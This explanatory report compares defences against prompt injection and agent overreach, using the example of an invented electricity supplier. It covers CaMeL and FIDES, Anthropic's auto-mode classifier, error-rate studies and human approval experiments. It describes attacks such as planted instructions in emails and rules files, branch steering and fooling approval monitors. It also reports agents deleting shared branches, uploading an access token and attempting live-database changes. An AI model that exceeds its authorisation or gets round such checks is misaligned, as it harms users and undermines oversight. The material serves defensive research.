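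A language model mixes everything it reads, so after one untrusted email the gate has to treat everything the model writes as untrusted, including parts that have nothing to do with the email. *Sightline* (2026) calls the buildup of unnecessary "untrusted" labels "label creep" and tries to remove them by estimating which inputs shaped each tool call. In a replay of recorded attacks on a small model, none of the 34 attack calls got past a policy like that of FIDES, but the sample is small, and the method lost the label on a few of the links between an attack call and the text behind it.

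### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), avoids the problem by never showing untrusted data to the model that makes the plan. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the software developer Simon Willison to divide the work between two models. The supplier's agent would work like this:

1. A "privileged" model receives the employee's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program that handles the account. It never sees the emails or the call notes.
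2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When the program fetches the email, the interpreter stores the text in a variable and records where it came from.
3. If the program needs something from the email, such as the date of the notice, it passes the variable to a "quarantined" model. This model can read the text but has no tools. The interpreter stores its answer in another variable, which keeps the record of the email's origin.
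4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the origins of the values with the policy and either makes the call or refuses it.

Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to disconnect the neighbours as well. The privileged model never reads the email, so the instruction can't add a step to the plan. The quarantined model does read it and may be misled, but the most that model can do is return a wrong value. This protection doesn't depend on a classifier recognising the attack.

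FIDES is more flexible. Its planning model may open a variable and read the contents, but everything it decides afterwards carries the untrusted label. The next step in a task can therefore depend on what an email contains, though the gate may block that step. The planning model can also request an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no, which leaves little room for a planted instruction.

### Results on AgentDojo

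Researchers mostly test these designs on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. It plants an attacker's instructions in the data the agent reads, then measures how often the attack succeeds and how often the agent completes the user's task.

Costa and colleagues found that 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o. None succeeded once a gate enforced the label policies, although AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three against FIDES that the researchers judged to be harmless or misclassified. The cost was in completed tasks, shown here as percentages in the absence of an attack:

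| Agent (GPT-4o) | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policy | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovers much of the task performance lost to the labels, except in travel, where the policy already permits most tools and the model has difficulty using the variables. Many of the banking failures are intended, because those tasks require the agent to follow instructions it reads in a file, which the policy forbids.

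The absence of successful attacks is weaker evidence of security than it seems, because Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company has to decide which sources to trust without knowing which ones future attacks will use.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report newer figures for CaMeL. They divided the AgentDojo tasks among teams of agents and made 949 attack attempts per model and configuration. Without CaMeL, 36.1 percent of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5 percent against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. Protecting each agent with CaMeL cut the average success rate across five models from 12.9 to 0.2 percent. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the GPT-5.5 result may reflect which attacks the benchmark includes, since attackers who adapt their methods have had some success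 against every leading model in a large-scale test. AgentDojo may now be too easy to show what CaMeL adds to the strongest models.

The attacks that still succeeded all exploited the same weakness. When one agent instructs another, it may include text from an outside source in its message, and the second agent treats the whole message as a trusted request. When Peters-Gill and colleagues sent instructions and outside data through separate channels, no attack succeeded. A company that checks each agent separately could easily overlook this weakness.

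*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) seems too generous in describing CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of other agents. On a second benchmark of professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points with the two strongest models. They ran CaMeL without any policy on data, so these figures reflect only the effect of protecting the plan.

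Adding data policies can reduce the number of tasks a system completes. In the AgentDojo tests of *SPA* (2026), another system that plans before it reads, only four of 949 attacks succeeded without data policies. Turning the policies on stopped those four but reduced task completion from 53.0 to 29.0 percent, mainly because the gate blocked untrusted results from passing to more trusted tools.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons are unfair, because a cautious company would not let an ordinary agent take consequential actions without human approval. They therefore counted the approvals each agent would need on the AgentDojo tasks it completed. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, the ordinary agent needed 48.2 on average and FIDES 18.8. Their own agent, Prudentia, which takes the policies into account when planning,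 completed 59.1 percent of tasks with no approvals, compared with 50.1 percent for FIDES and 24.3 percent for the ordinary agent. On this measure, tracking data saves people work, at least if they would otherwise have reviewed every consequential action.

### The second notice

CaMeL's protected plan would not by itself stop the disconnection in the invented case. Suppose the plan is to look for two notices, disconnect the household if both exist and otherwise stop. A forged email can't add a step to this plan, but it can determine which branch the program takes. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "branch steering" and do not count it as a breach of the plan.

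A yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model wouldn't help either. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy might accept such an answer as a basis for a consequential action, because a single bit of information is unlikely to carry an attack. That is reasonable for planted instructions, but a forger who wants the household cut off only needs the model to answer "yes" when asked whether there was a second notice.

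The supplier therefore needs a policy on the data, such as the earlier rule that notice dates must come from its own mailing system. Labels can enforce this rule if the disconnection tool requires the date of the second notice and accepts it only with a trusted label. The gate would then refuse a date from the email, even if that date were correct.

An employee could then look for the notice in the mailing system and confirm it. Kolluri and colleagues call this step "endorsement"; a person marks a piece of data as trusted, and the agent continues from there. In their example, an email lists ten harmless tasks, and one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. The supplier should have its employee endorse only the date, because endorsing the whole email would also mark any instruction hidden in it as trusted.

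### Wrong values from trusted sources

A label shows where a value came from, but a trusted source can still supply the wrong value. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to send a summary to their manager, but the agent takes the legal team's address from the company directory. The directory is trusted, so checking provenance alone would not stop the message.

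Their gate, IntentFlow, also checks the values that determine whom or what an action reaches against a record of what the user authorised. Ameur and colleagues tested it on 50 cases of this kind. A provenance check let all 50 wrong actions through, while IntentFlow blocked them all and allowed all 50 harmless tasks. A simplified version of CaMeL also blocked every wrong action, but it rejected 16 of the harmless tasks because it required each value to appear word for word in the user's request.

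In a broader set of 200 attacks, 50.5 percent succeeded against provenance alone and 12.0 percent against IntentFlow. Every attack that got past IntentFlow changed the content of a message, event or file rather than its destination.

These results probably overstate how well IntentFlow works. Ameur and colleagues wrote the test cases themselves and gave the gate a correct record of the user's intentions. In the broader set, its input also identified which documents contained attacks. In a separate test involving network addresses, IntentFlow blocked every attack but allowed only 14 of 30 harmless requests.

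The supplier could make the same kind of mistake if its database listed a former tenant's debt under the new tenant's address. Every value in the order would come from a trusted source, but the wrong household would lose power. IntentFlow could catch the mistake only if the employee's request made clear which customer they meant.

### Cutting permissions to what the task needs

Some manipulation will get past any check on influence, so it also matters how much a manipulated agent could do. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) recommended giving every program only the permissions its job requires, a principle known as least privilege. The principle is hard to apply to agents because people often don't know in advance which permissions a task will require.

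Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigate this question experimentally in *Aletheia*. They study the rules files that coding agents read. An attacker can use these files to make an agent request access it does not need. In their main example, a developer asks for a function to be renamed, but the rules file contains an instruction to upload an archive to an outside server first. A language model translates that instruction into three permissions: to read the archive, run a transfer program and connect to the server.

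Aletheia runs the renaming task once with every permission, and then once more for each permission with only that one removed. The project starts in the same state each time, and the agent still sees the instruction to upload the archive. Tests written independently of the rules file check whether the renamed function works. Aletheia classes a permission p as unnecessary under this condition:

Unnecessary(p) ⇔ Pass(Y) ∧ Pass(Y₋ₚ) ∧ A₋ₚ ⊊ A

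Y is the program produced with all permissions, and Y₋ₚ is the one produced without permission p. Both have to pass the tests. A and A₋ₚ are the sets of operations the agent can perform in the two runs, and the last part requires A₋ₚ to be strictly smaller than A. Without this requirement, removing permission to read one file would seem harmless when the agent could still read the whole folder.

Aletheia flagged all 314 rules files that contained attacks and three of 85 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 3.5 percent. Shi and colleagues used only the renaming task and one model, GPT-5.5. Renaming a function requires so little access that almost any extra permission would be unnecessary, so the perfect detection rate is less surprising. The low false-alarm rate may mean most of the harmless files called for little beyond the basic access every run had.

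If the agent succeeds without a permission, the result shows, within the limits of the tests, that this task can be done without it. It does not show that whoever requested the permission was malicious, because another task may need it. If the agent fails, the permission may still be unnecessary, since the agent could have chosen a poor plan or run out of time. Removing every flagged permission at once may also be a mistake, because an agent with two editing tools can lose either one and still manage, but perhaps not both.

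The supplier could run such a test on past accounts. It would probably find that the agent never needs to change the record of notices or disconnect households outside its list of cases. Removing those permissions would prevent a manipulated agent from forging a notice and would limit how many households it could disconnect. But the agent needs permission to disconnect the household it is working on, so removing unneeded permissions can't protect that household.

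It could even make matters worse, because the test would class access to the call notes as unnecessary. The supplier's rule refers only to the medical flag, so the agent can complete every disconnection without opening the notes. Preventing this would require a test case in which a note mentions a dialysis machine, and someone would add one only if they already knew that the notes matter.

### What a pass means

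Suppose an employee finds the second notice in the mailing system, the tools are intact, and the agent's login covers only this account. The security reviewer can now pass the disconnection. This means the reviewer knows of no way an attacker could have caused it, under a threat model that trusts the employee, the mailing system and the tools. The review does not rule out an employee with a grudge. It also does not show that the agent understood the case correctly, which is why Kolluri and colleagues say that information-flow control can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks.

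The order may also still be unfair to the household. The note about the dialysis machine is an unconfirmed remark by a caller, so a security reviewer would class it as untrusted. CaMeL would keep it from the planning model, and a strict policy would not let the agent act on it. The supplier could make an exception that lets untrusted information delay a disconnection but never cause one. Some customers might then invent a medical need, and the supplier would be paid late. The supplier has to decide whether protecting the patient justifies accepting some false claims and late payments, and it can't get that answer from a threat model.

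## Can a second AI model decide which actions are safe?

The supplier wants the call notes read before each disconnection, and a language model can do that for every account. It can recognise a medical need in an ordinary remark, and it reads the last account of the day as carefully as the first, whereas people get tired. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts and over time stop paying close attention to what they approve. Auto mode hands most of those approvals to a second model.

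Anthropic had seen its own agents go further than their users wanted while trying to help. One deleted shared branches of a code project after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third attempted changes to a live database. None of these cases involved an attacker.

### How auto mode checks an action

Auto mode lets actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without a check by the second model. It does the same for actions the user has specifically allowed, but it suspends very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python program, because almost any command could use them to skip the check. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead unchecked, since developers can review them through version control. The second model, a classifier, checks everything else, including shell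 commands, web requests and changes outside the project. In March 2026 the classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6, working from written instructions.

The classifier starts with a fast filter that gives a one-word verdict and is told to err on the side of blocking. If the filter allows the action, the action runs. If not, the same model rereads the same material and reasons step by step before it decides. Most actions pass the filter, so the model uses the slower reasoning only on the few that look doubtful.

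More than twenty default rules describe what to block, such as destroying data, disabling logs or sending internal data to outside services. The classifier must also decide whether the user authorised the action. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to "clean up my branches" does not permit a mass deletion.

The classifier gets only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could persuade the classifier to approve an action it would otherwise block, and removes tool results because planted instructions usually arrive in them. Including both made the classifier worse at catching agents that overstepped. With only the tool calls and no user messages, it missed the fewest harmful actions but also blocked things users had plainly asked for.

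This design would hide a serious danger from the supplier's classifier. The call notes are a tool result, so the classifier would receive only the employee's request and the disconnection order, neither of which mentions dialysis. If the supplier passed the notes to the classifier, it might catch the danger, but anyone able to get text into the notes could then try to influence it.

When the classifier refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user for input. If it is running where no user can respond, it stops.

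### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also lets through some harmful actions that the filter had caught. Anthropic calls the 17 percent "the honest number", and it is the most relevant figure for an agent that oversteps. It is also the least certain, because with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. The 10,000 ordinary calls also came from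 Anthropic's employees, whose work may differ from that of other users.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed set of code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of something similar as consent. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

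The supplier's employee might well give an instruction of this kind, such as "Deal with the overdue accounts on today's list", which could mean disconnecting them or only sending letters. A classifier could easily recognise that a disconnection is serious, but it would have to guess which one the employee meant. Even a correct guess would concern only whether the employee consented to a disconnection, and nobody has asked the people in the house.

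### Later tests and the move to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports two tests by outside organisations working with the company. Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting. When Apollo retested the classifier, including on attacks Anthropic had never had access to, the overall miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

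That figure includes the attacks Anthropic had worked on, so the attacks it had not seen are better evidence. On those, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught. So the improvement seems to extend beyond the examples Apollo shared. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted, so 7 percent is not an estimate for ordinary use.

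Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test attacks that use planted instructions. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The attacks succeeded 5.83 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its own automatic reviewer.

We can learn little from this result about what the classifier adds, because an average of only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with auto mode off and no permission checks. The attacks had also been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible (at 95 percent confidence) with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 percent. Counting each of the 72 scenarios only once raises that limit to about 4 percent, and even this applies only to attacks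 like the ones tested.

Anthropic nevertheless considered the evidence strong enough to make auto mode the default. It also cited an experiment in which auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several individual and team plans started in auto mode. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on those plans. The classifier now often works with nobody watching. Soldani (2026) warns in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* that a scheduled task can run with every connected credential while a classifier, instead of a person, approves its actions.

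In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agreed that automatic checks are better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he wanted more independent confirmation of the results on planted instructions. Later that month, according to Crosley in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, an outside researcher reported defeating the gate. The samples were small, and the attack was not in the commissioned test.

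### Independent measurements

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates on harder cases. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the reach of the action or the risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0 percent of those that exceeded the user's authorisation.

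This was partly because 36.8 percent of the actions were edits inside the project, which the classifier doesn't check. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing a file. The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it examined, missing 70.3 percent of the harmful ones and blocking 31.9 percent of the harmless ones.

Ji and colleagues point out that their results don't contradict Anthropic's, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests, similar to the questions of consent that Anthropic had already found difficult. The test dates from April, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since, so the current figures may be better. Even so, the same gate had a miss rate of 17 percent in one test and 81 percent in another, which shows how much an error rate depends on the cases tested.

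A classifier can also fail because it lacks the information it needs. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a routine command to clear out old build files and rebuild a program. The same command can delete only temporary files in one project and the source code in another whose build instructions are written differently, so a classifier can't determine from the command alone whether it is safe.

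Wu and colleagues built an alternative called Caper. Like Tether, it tries out each command in isolation and keeps the changes only if they pass, but a language model makes the decision, based on a short report of what the command did. They compared it with auto mode's approval process inside Claude Code, using the same agent and the same reviewing model for both:

| Share of tasks ending in harm | Auto mode | Caper in Claude Code |
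|---|---|---|
| 682 development tasks with varied dangers | 14.8% | 10.0% |
| 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool | 62.7% | 6.9% |

The reviewing model came from OpenAI and the agent from another developer, so these figures apply to auto mode's design, not to the product Anthropic sells. Without an approval step, the same agent caused harm in 19.7 and 71.6 percent of the tasks. It ran in different software, though, so the comparison is only approximate.

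The reports also reduced false alarms. Each task with hidden harm had a harmless twin with the same request and command. In Wu and colleagues' own software, a reviewer that saw the whole conversation blocked 61.8 percent of the twins without the report and 1.0 percent with it. Asking the model to predict the effects instead cut harm to 3.9 percent, compared with 7.8 percent with observed effects. But false alarms stayed at 61.8 percent, because the model couldn't tell whether the harm it predicted would occur.

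Caper works only for effects that the software can contain and reverse. Testing a disconnection on a copy of the supplier's database would show the change to the account but, like the formal models, would show nothing about the patient.

### Acting on a probability

Auto mode's classifier either allows or blocks an action. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a gate called JevAct that acts on probabilities. Before deployment, a language model turns a company's policy into yes-or-no questions and small programs. When the agent proposes to change a record, the programs check facts such as dates and amounts. A "decision model" produces probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text. It handles the questions that depend on the conversation, such as whether an airline customer asked to cancel.

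JevAct counts the answer as "no" only when

P(yes) ≤ 0.05

If the model estimates a 10 percent chance that the customer asked for the cancellation, this question won't stop the cancellation. The gate stops an action only when the model is nearly certain that something is wrong, which limits false alarms but lets doubtful actions through.

Whether that is sensible depends on the costs. Let v be the probability that an action breaks the rule, M the cost of letting a bad action through and F the cost of blocking a good one. Blocking is better on average when

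v × M > (1 − v) × F, which is the same as v > F / (F + M)

A threshold of v = 0.95 is right if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss. For the supplier, a miss is probably worse, since a wrong disconnection could kill someone, while a wrongly delayed one means a late payment. If a miss were 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the supplier should block at a 5 percent chance of a violation. This calculation assumes accurate probabilities, which, according to the paper, a decision model may not supply.

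JevAct also stops checking too soon for a consequential action. After it rejects two proposals, it tells the agent to reply to the user instead of trying again, but the agent's next proposal goes through without a check. This violates Anderson's requirement that nothing can bypass the check. Auto mode's fallback to a person seems much safer.

The results mostly measure whether agents finish their tasks. On telecom support tasks, all eight agents improved with JevAct, and Claude Opus 4.6 went from solving 39.5 percent of tasks in all three attempts to solving 80.7 percent. The main failure on these tasks was giving up too early, which JevAct has a separate check for, so the gain isn't evidence that JevAct prevents harm. The gain also disappeared when the researchers used a different model to play the customer.

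The airline tasks are a better test, because the agent can break the company's policy by booking, changing or cancelling a flight. On these tasks, four of six agents improved on the three-attempt measure and two got worse. In a single run with GPT-4.1 as the agent, the success rate rose from 50.0 percent to 72.0 percent with the whole gate. It was 68.0 percent with the programs alone and 57.1 percent with the decision model's questions alone, so most of the benefit in that run seems to have come from ordinary code.

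The questions also failed to cover 42 of the 101 incorrect actions that the researchers examined, because the questions described the company's policy and not what the customer had asked for. Formal proofs are limited in the same way, since an action can follow the rules without being what the person intended. A model that reads ordinary language still has this problem if its instructions come only from the policy.

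### Does the checker share the agent's errors?

A second model's review is less useful if that model makes the same mistakes as the one it checks. The clearest case is an agent reviewing its own actions. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code and other actions, presented either as the model's own earlier turn in the conversation or as material from a user in a fresh conversation. Models rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. In one test, this made them five times as likely to approve code that followed planted instructions.

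Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. The effect depended on where the code appeared in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually written the code. Khullar and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, warn that developers who test a monitor on a fixed set of examples may therefore overestimate how well it will check its own actions. Auto mode should largely avoid this problem, because its classifier works separately and never receives the agent's explanations.

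A fresh conversation doesn't remove errors that come from training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes are more alike when the models share a developer or base design, and when they are more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve. If that continues, a stronger checker will make fewer errors overall, but a larger share of them will be errors the agent also makes.

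Decision models work differently but seem to have the same problem. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a decision model was right 99.8 percent of the time on items that 13 other language models all judged correctly, so it made few errors that none of the others made. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also reports that the two kinds of model make errors in the same places. Both papers tested judgments of written answers, and none of these four papers measured how often an agent and its gate fail together on a harmful action.

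Using a second model from a different developer may help somewhat. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by a Claude model. Two reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the mixed pair may have found more errors because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer, not because the two models differ. The study has a single author and tested the detection of mistakes in documents and code, not dangerous actions.

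Even current models can be poor reviewers. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) reports that coding models asked whether a finished program was correct were right 53 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Judging whether an action is safe is a different task and may be easier, but the result is a reason not to assume that a capable agent will also be good at checking.

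The sources that checking models read may matter more than which models do the checking. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) tested models that approve payments by comparing each one with a source such as an invoice or a company's supplier records. Every attack that reliably led models to approve a fraud came through one source and fooled only the models that read it. Models from different developers failed together if they shared that source.

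In the supplier case, this means two excellent models reading the same forged email could both accept the second notice, while a much weaker model checking the mailing system would find no record of it. Adding sources won't help with the dialysis machine, because only the call notes mention it. If the checker doesn't read them or dismisses the remark, no other record will reveal the mistake.

### What approval means for one household

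Suppose the supplier gives a model the call notes and tests it on 1,000 past accounts where a disconnection would have been dangerous. The model misses 50 of them, or 5 percent. That is useful to know, and may be better than anything the supplier had before. But when the model approves a new disconnection, the supplier doesn't know whether this household is like the 950 the model caught or the 50 it missed.

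A measured error rate applies to new accounts only as far as they resemble the old ones, and unlike a proof, it guarantees nothing about any one household. If callers begin to describe medical needs in another language, or someone learns which phrases make the model approve, the old rate may no longer hold. The supplier would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or its instructions. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

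## Do human approvers catch dangerous actions?

Anthropic's largest experiment suggests that people usually don't notice when an action is dangerous, at least when the request to approve it comes in a long series of permission prompts. The company's advice that users should review high-stakes actions themselves depends on people noticing the danger.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic reported the experiment in the August 2026 announcement that made auto mode the default in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for Anthropic and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved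 it.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the 13.6 percent may not carry over to ordinary work. Anthropic sells the product that performed better, and it published the result to support a decision about that product. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and someone paid to finish a task in an artificial workspace may reasonably assume that nothing in it matters. It is also unclear how many of them could recognise a dangerous command, since they are called professional testers in Anthropic's text but developers in the caption of a chart that Willison describes. The decline over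 a session is even harder to interpret, because Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to make the swap. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. However, users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The comparison therefore supports the direction of the experiment's result but is weak evidence of its size.

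### Careful checks that missed the fault

A tester who clicks through prompts may not be trying very hard, but Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied people who did try. They asked 36 programmers to each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it failed the automatic checks and came with a comment that explained the problem. In the last two, it passed the checks but contained a "silent" defect. The instructions had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

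One silent defect was in a program that added up a member's charges. It ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A programmer could expose the mistake by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

The programmers fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained, the programmer rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

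In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmer did more checking than the required minimum, but often these checks could not have revealed the defect, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In 35 cases, the programmer produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of those, they did not see what the evidence meant, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

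Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The share of defects fixed ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another, so the averages also depend on which defects the researchers planted. One participant said the tasks had felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more in serious work.

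An employee of the electricity supplier could easily make the same kind of mistake. Asked to approve the disconnection, they open the account, find two dated notices, count the days and approve. They have checked, and they may feel sure of the result. But the second notice's date is in the account only because the agent copied it from an email, so checking the account again can't show whether the notice ever existed.

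### Reports of damaged files

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public complaints, dated February 2024 to March 2026, about agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 pointed out a weakness. Where the outcome was known, 40 percent of the harm was permanent.

Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, a setting many people call "YOLO mode". In 31, the approval prompt did not give the user the information they needed (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file. In another case, a request to replace one word in a file produced a prompt showing a dense line of shell script.

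These counts can't show what share of dangerous commands reviewers miss, because nobody files a complaint when a reviewer stops one. They also include only harm that someone noticed and chose to write about. Still, they suggest that the most common failure of human review is that it never takes place. Anthropic's usage figures are consistent with this. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62 percent of users have at some point used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands.

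### Fatigue and automation bias

Researchers usually attribute weak review to approval fatigue and automation bias. With approval fatigue, reviewers check less carefully as requests accumulate. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, and it can affect even the first request.

Psychologists were studying this decline in attention by the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals. He had volunteers watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed noticeably more after the first half hour. Security researchers later found a related problem with software prompts. In 2010, Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell found that people accept a consent dialog more readily when it looks like a familiar licence agreement. In a 2012 study by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues, only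 17 percent of people installing an Android app paid attention to the permissions it requested.

Besides habit, the design of a warning may affect whether people heed it. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Felt reported that Chrome users clicked through about 70 percent of warnings about insecure connections, compared with 33 percent for Firefox users. The browsers' warnings differed in design and timing, which may explain much of the gap.

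Early research on automation bias was mostly about aviation and industrial control. In "Ironies of automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating a task leaves the operator with the rare, difficult cases while taking away the practice needed to handle them. Linda Skitka and colleagues measured automation bias in 1999 with students in a simple flight simulator. Students with an automated aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to report, while students without the aid missed only 3 percent of the same events. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents make Bainbridge's problem worse, because users must supervise long chains of fast, unfamiliar steps and gradually lose the skills they need to do so.

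Fatigue seems to explain the smaller share of the misses in Anthropic's experiment. Testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so most of the misses would have happened even if their performance had not declined. The programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues improved, fixing 28 percent of silent defects in the first half and 51 percent in the second. Their problem looks more like automation bias, because many of them took a passed check to mean that the work was done.

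Dangerous actions may also be harder to catch when they are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search for tools in cluttered pictures, a task meant to resemble baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a whole session. Two smaller experiments with agents used a much higher proportion of bad requests, and their reviewers did far better.

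In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), each volunteer received 12 requests, six of them harmful. With an ordinary approval prompt, the volunteers refused 45 percent of the harmful ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action separately blocked about 60 percent of those seven, slightly more than an automatic reviewer did.

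These experiments differ in too many ways to show that rarity caused the gap. Yan's prompts, for instance, described each action in plain language, and 18 prompts is a short session. Still, the results give reason to doubt that the 13.6 percent figure would hold under other conditions. They also suggest that reviewers might do better if an automatic filter first removed the harmless requests, so that a larger share of the rest were doubtful.

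### Remedies that researchers have tested

Showing reviewers more information has the best support so far. Hossain and colleagues studied actions that look harmless alone but complete something the user has forbidden. In their example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless on its own because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary.

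They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
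| The same facts, organised around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

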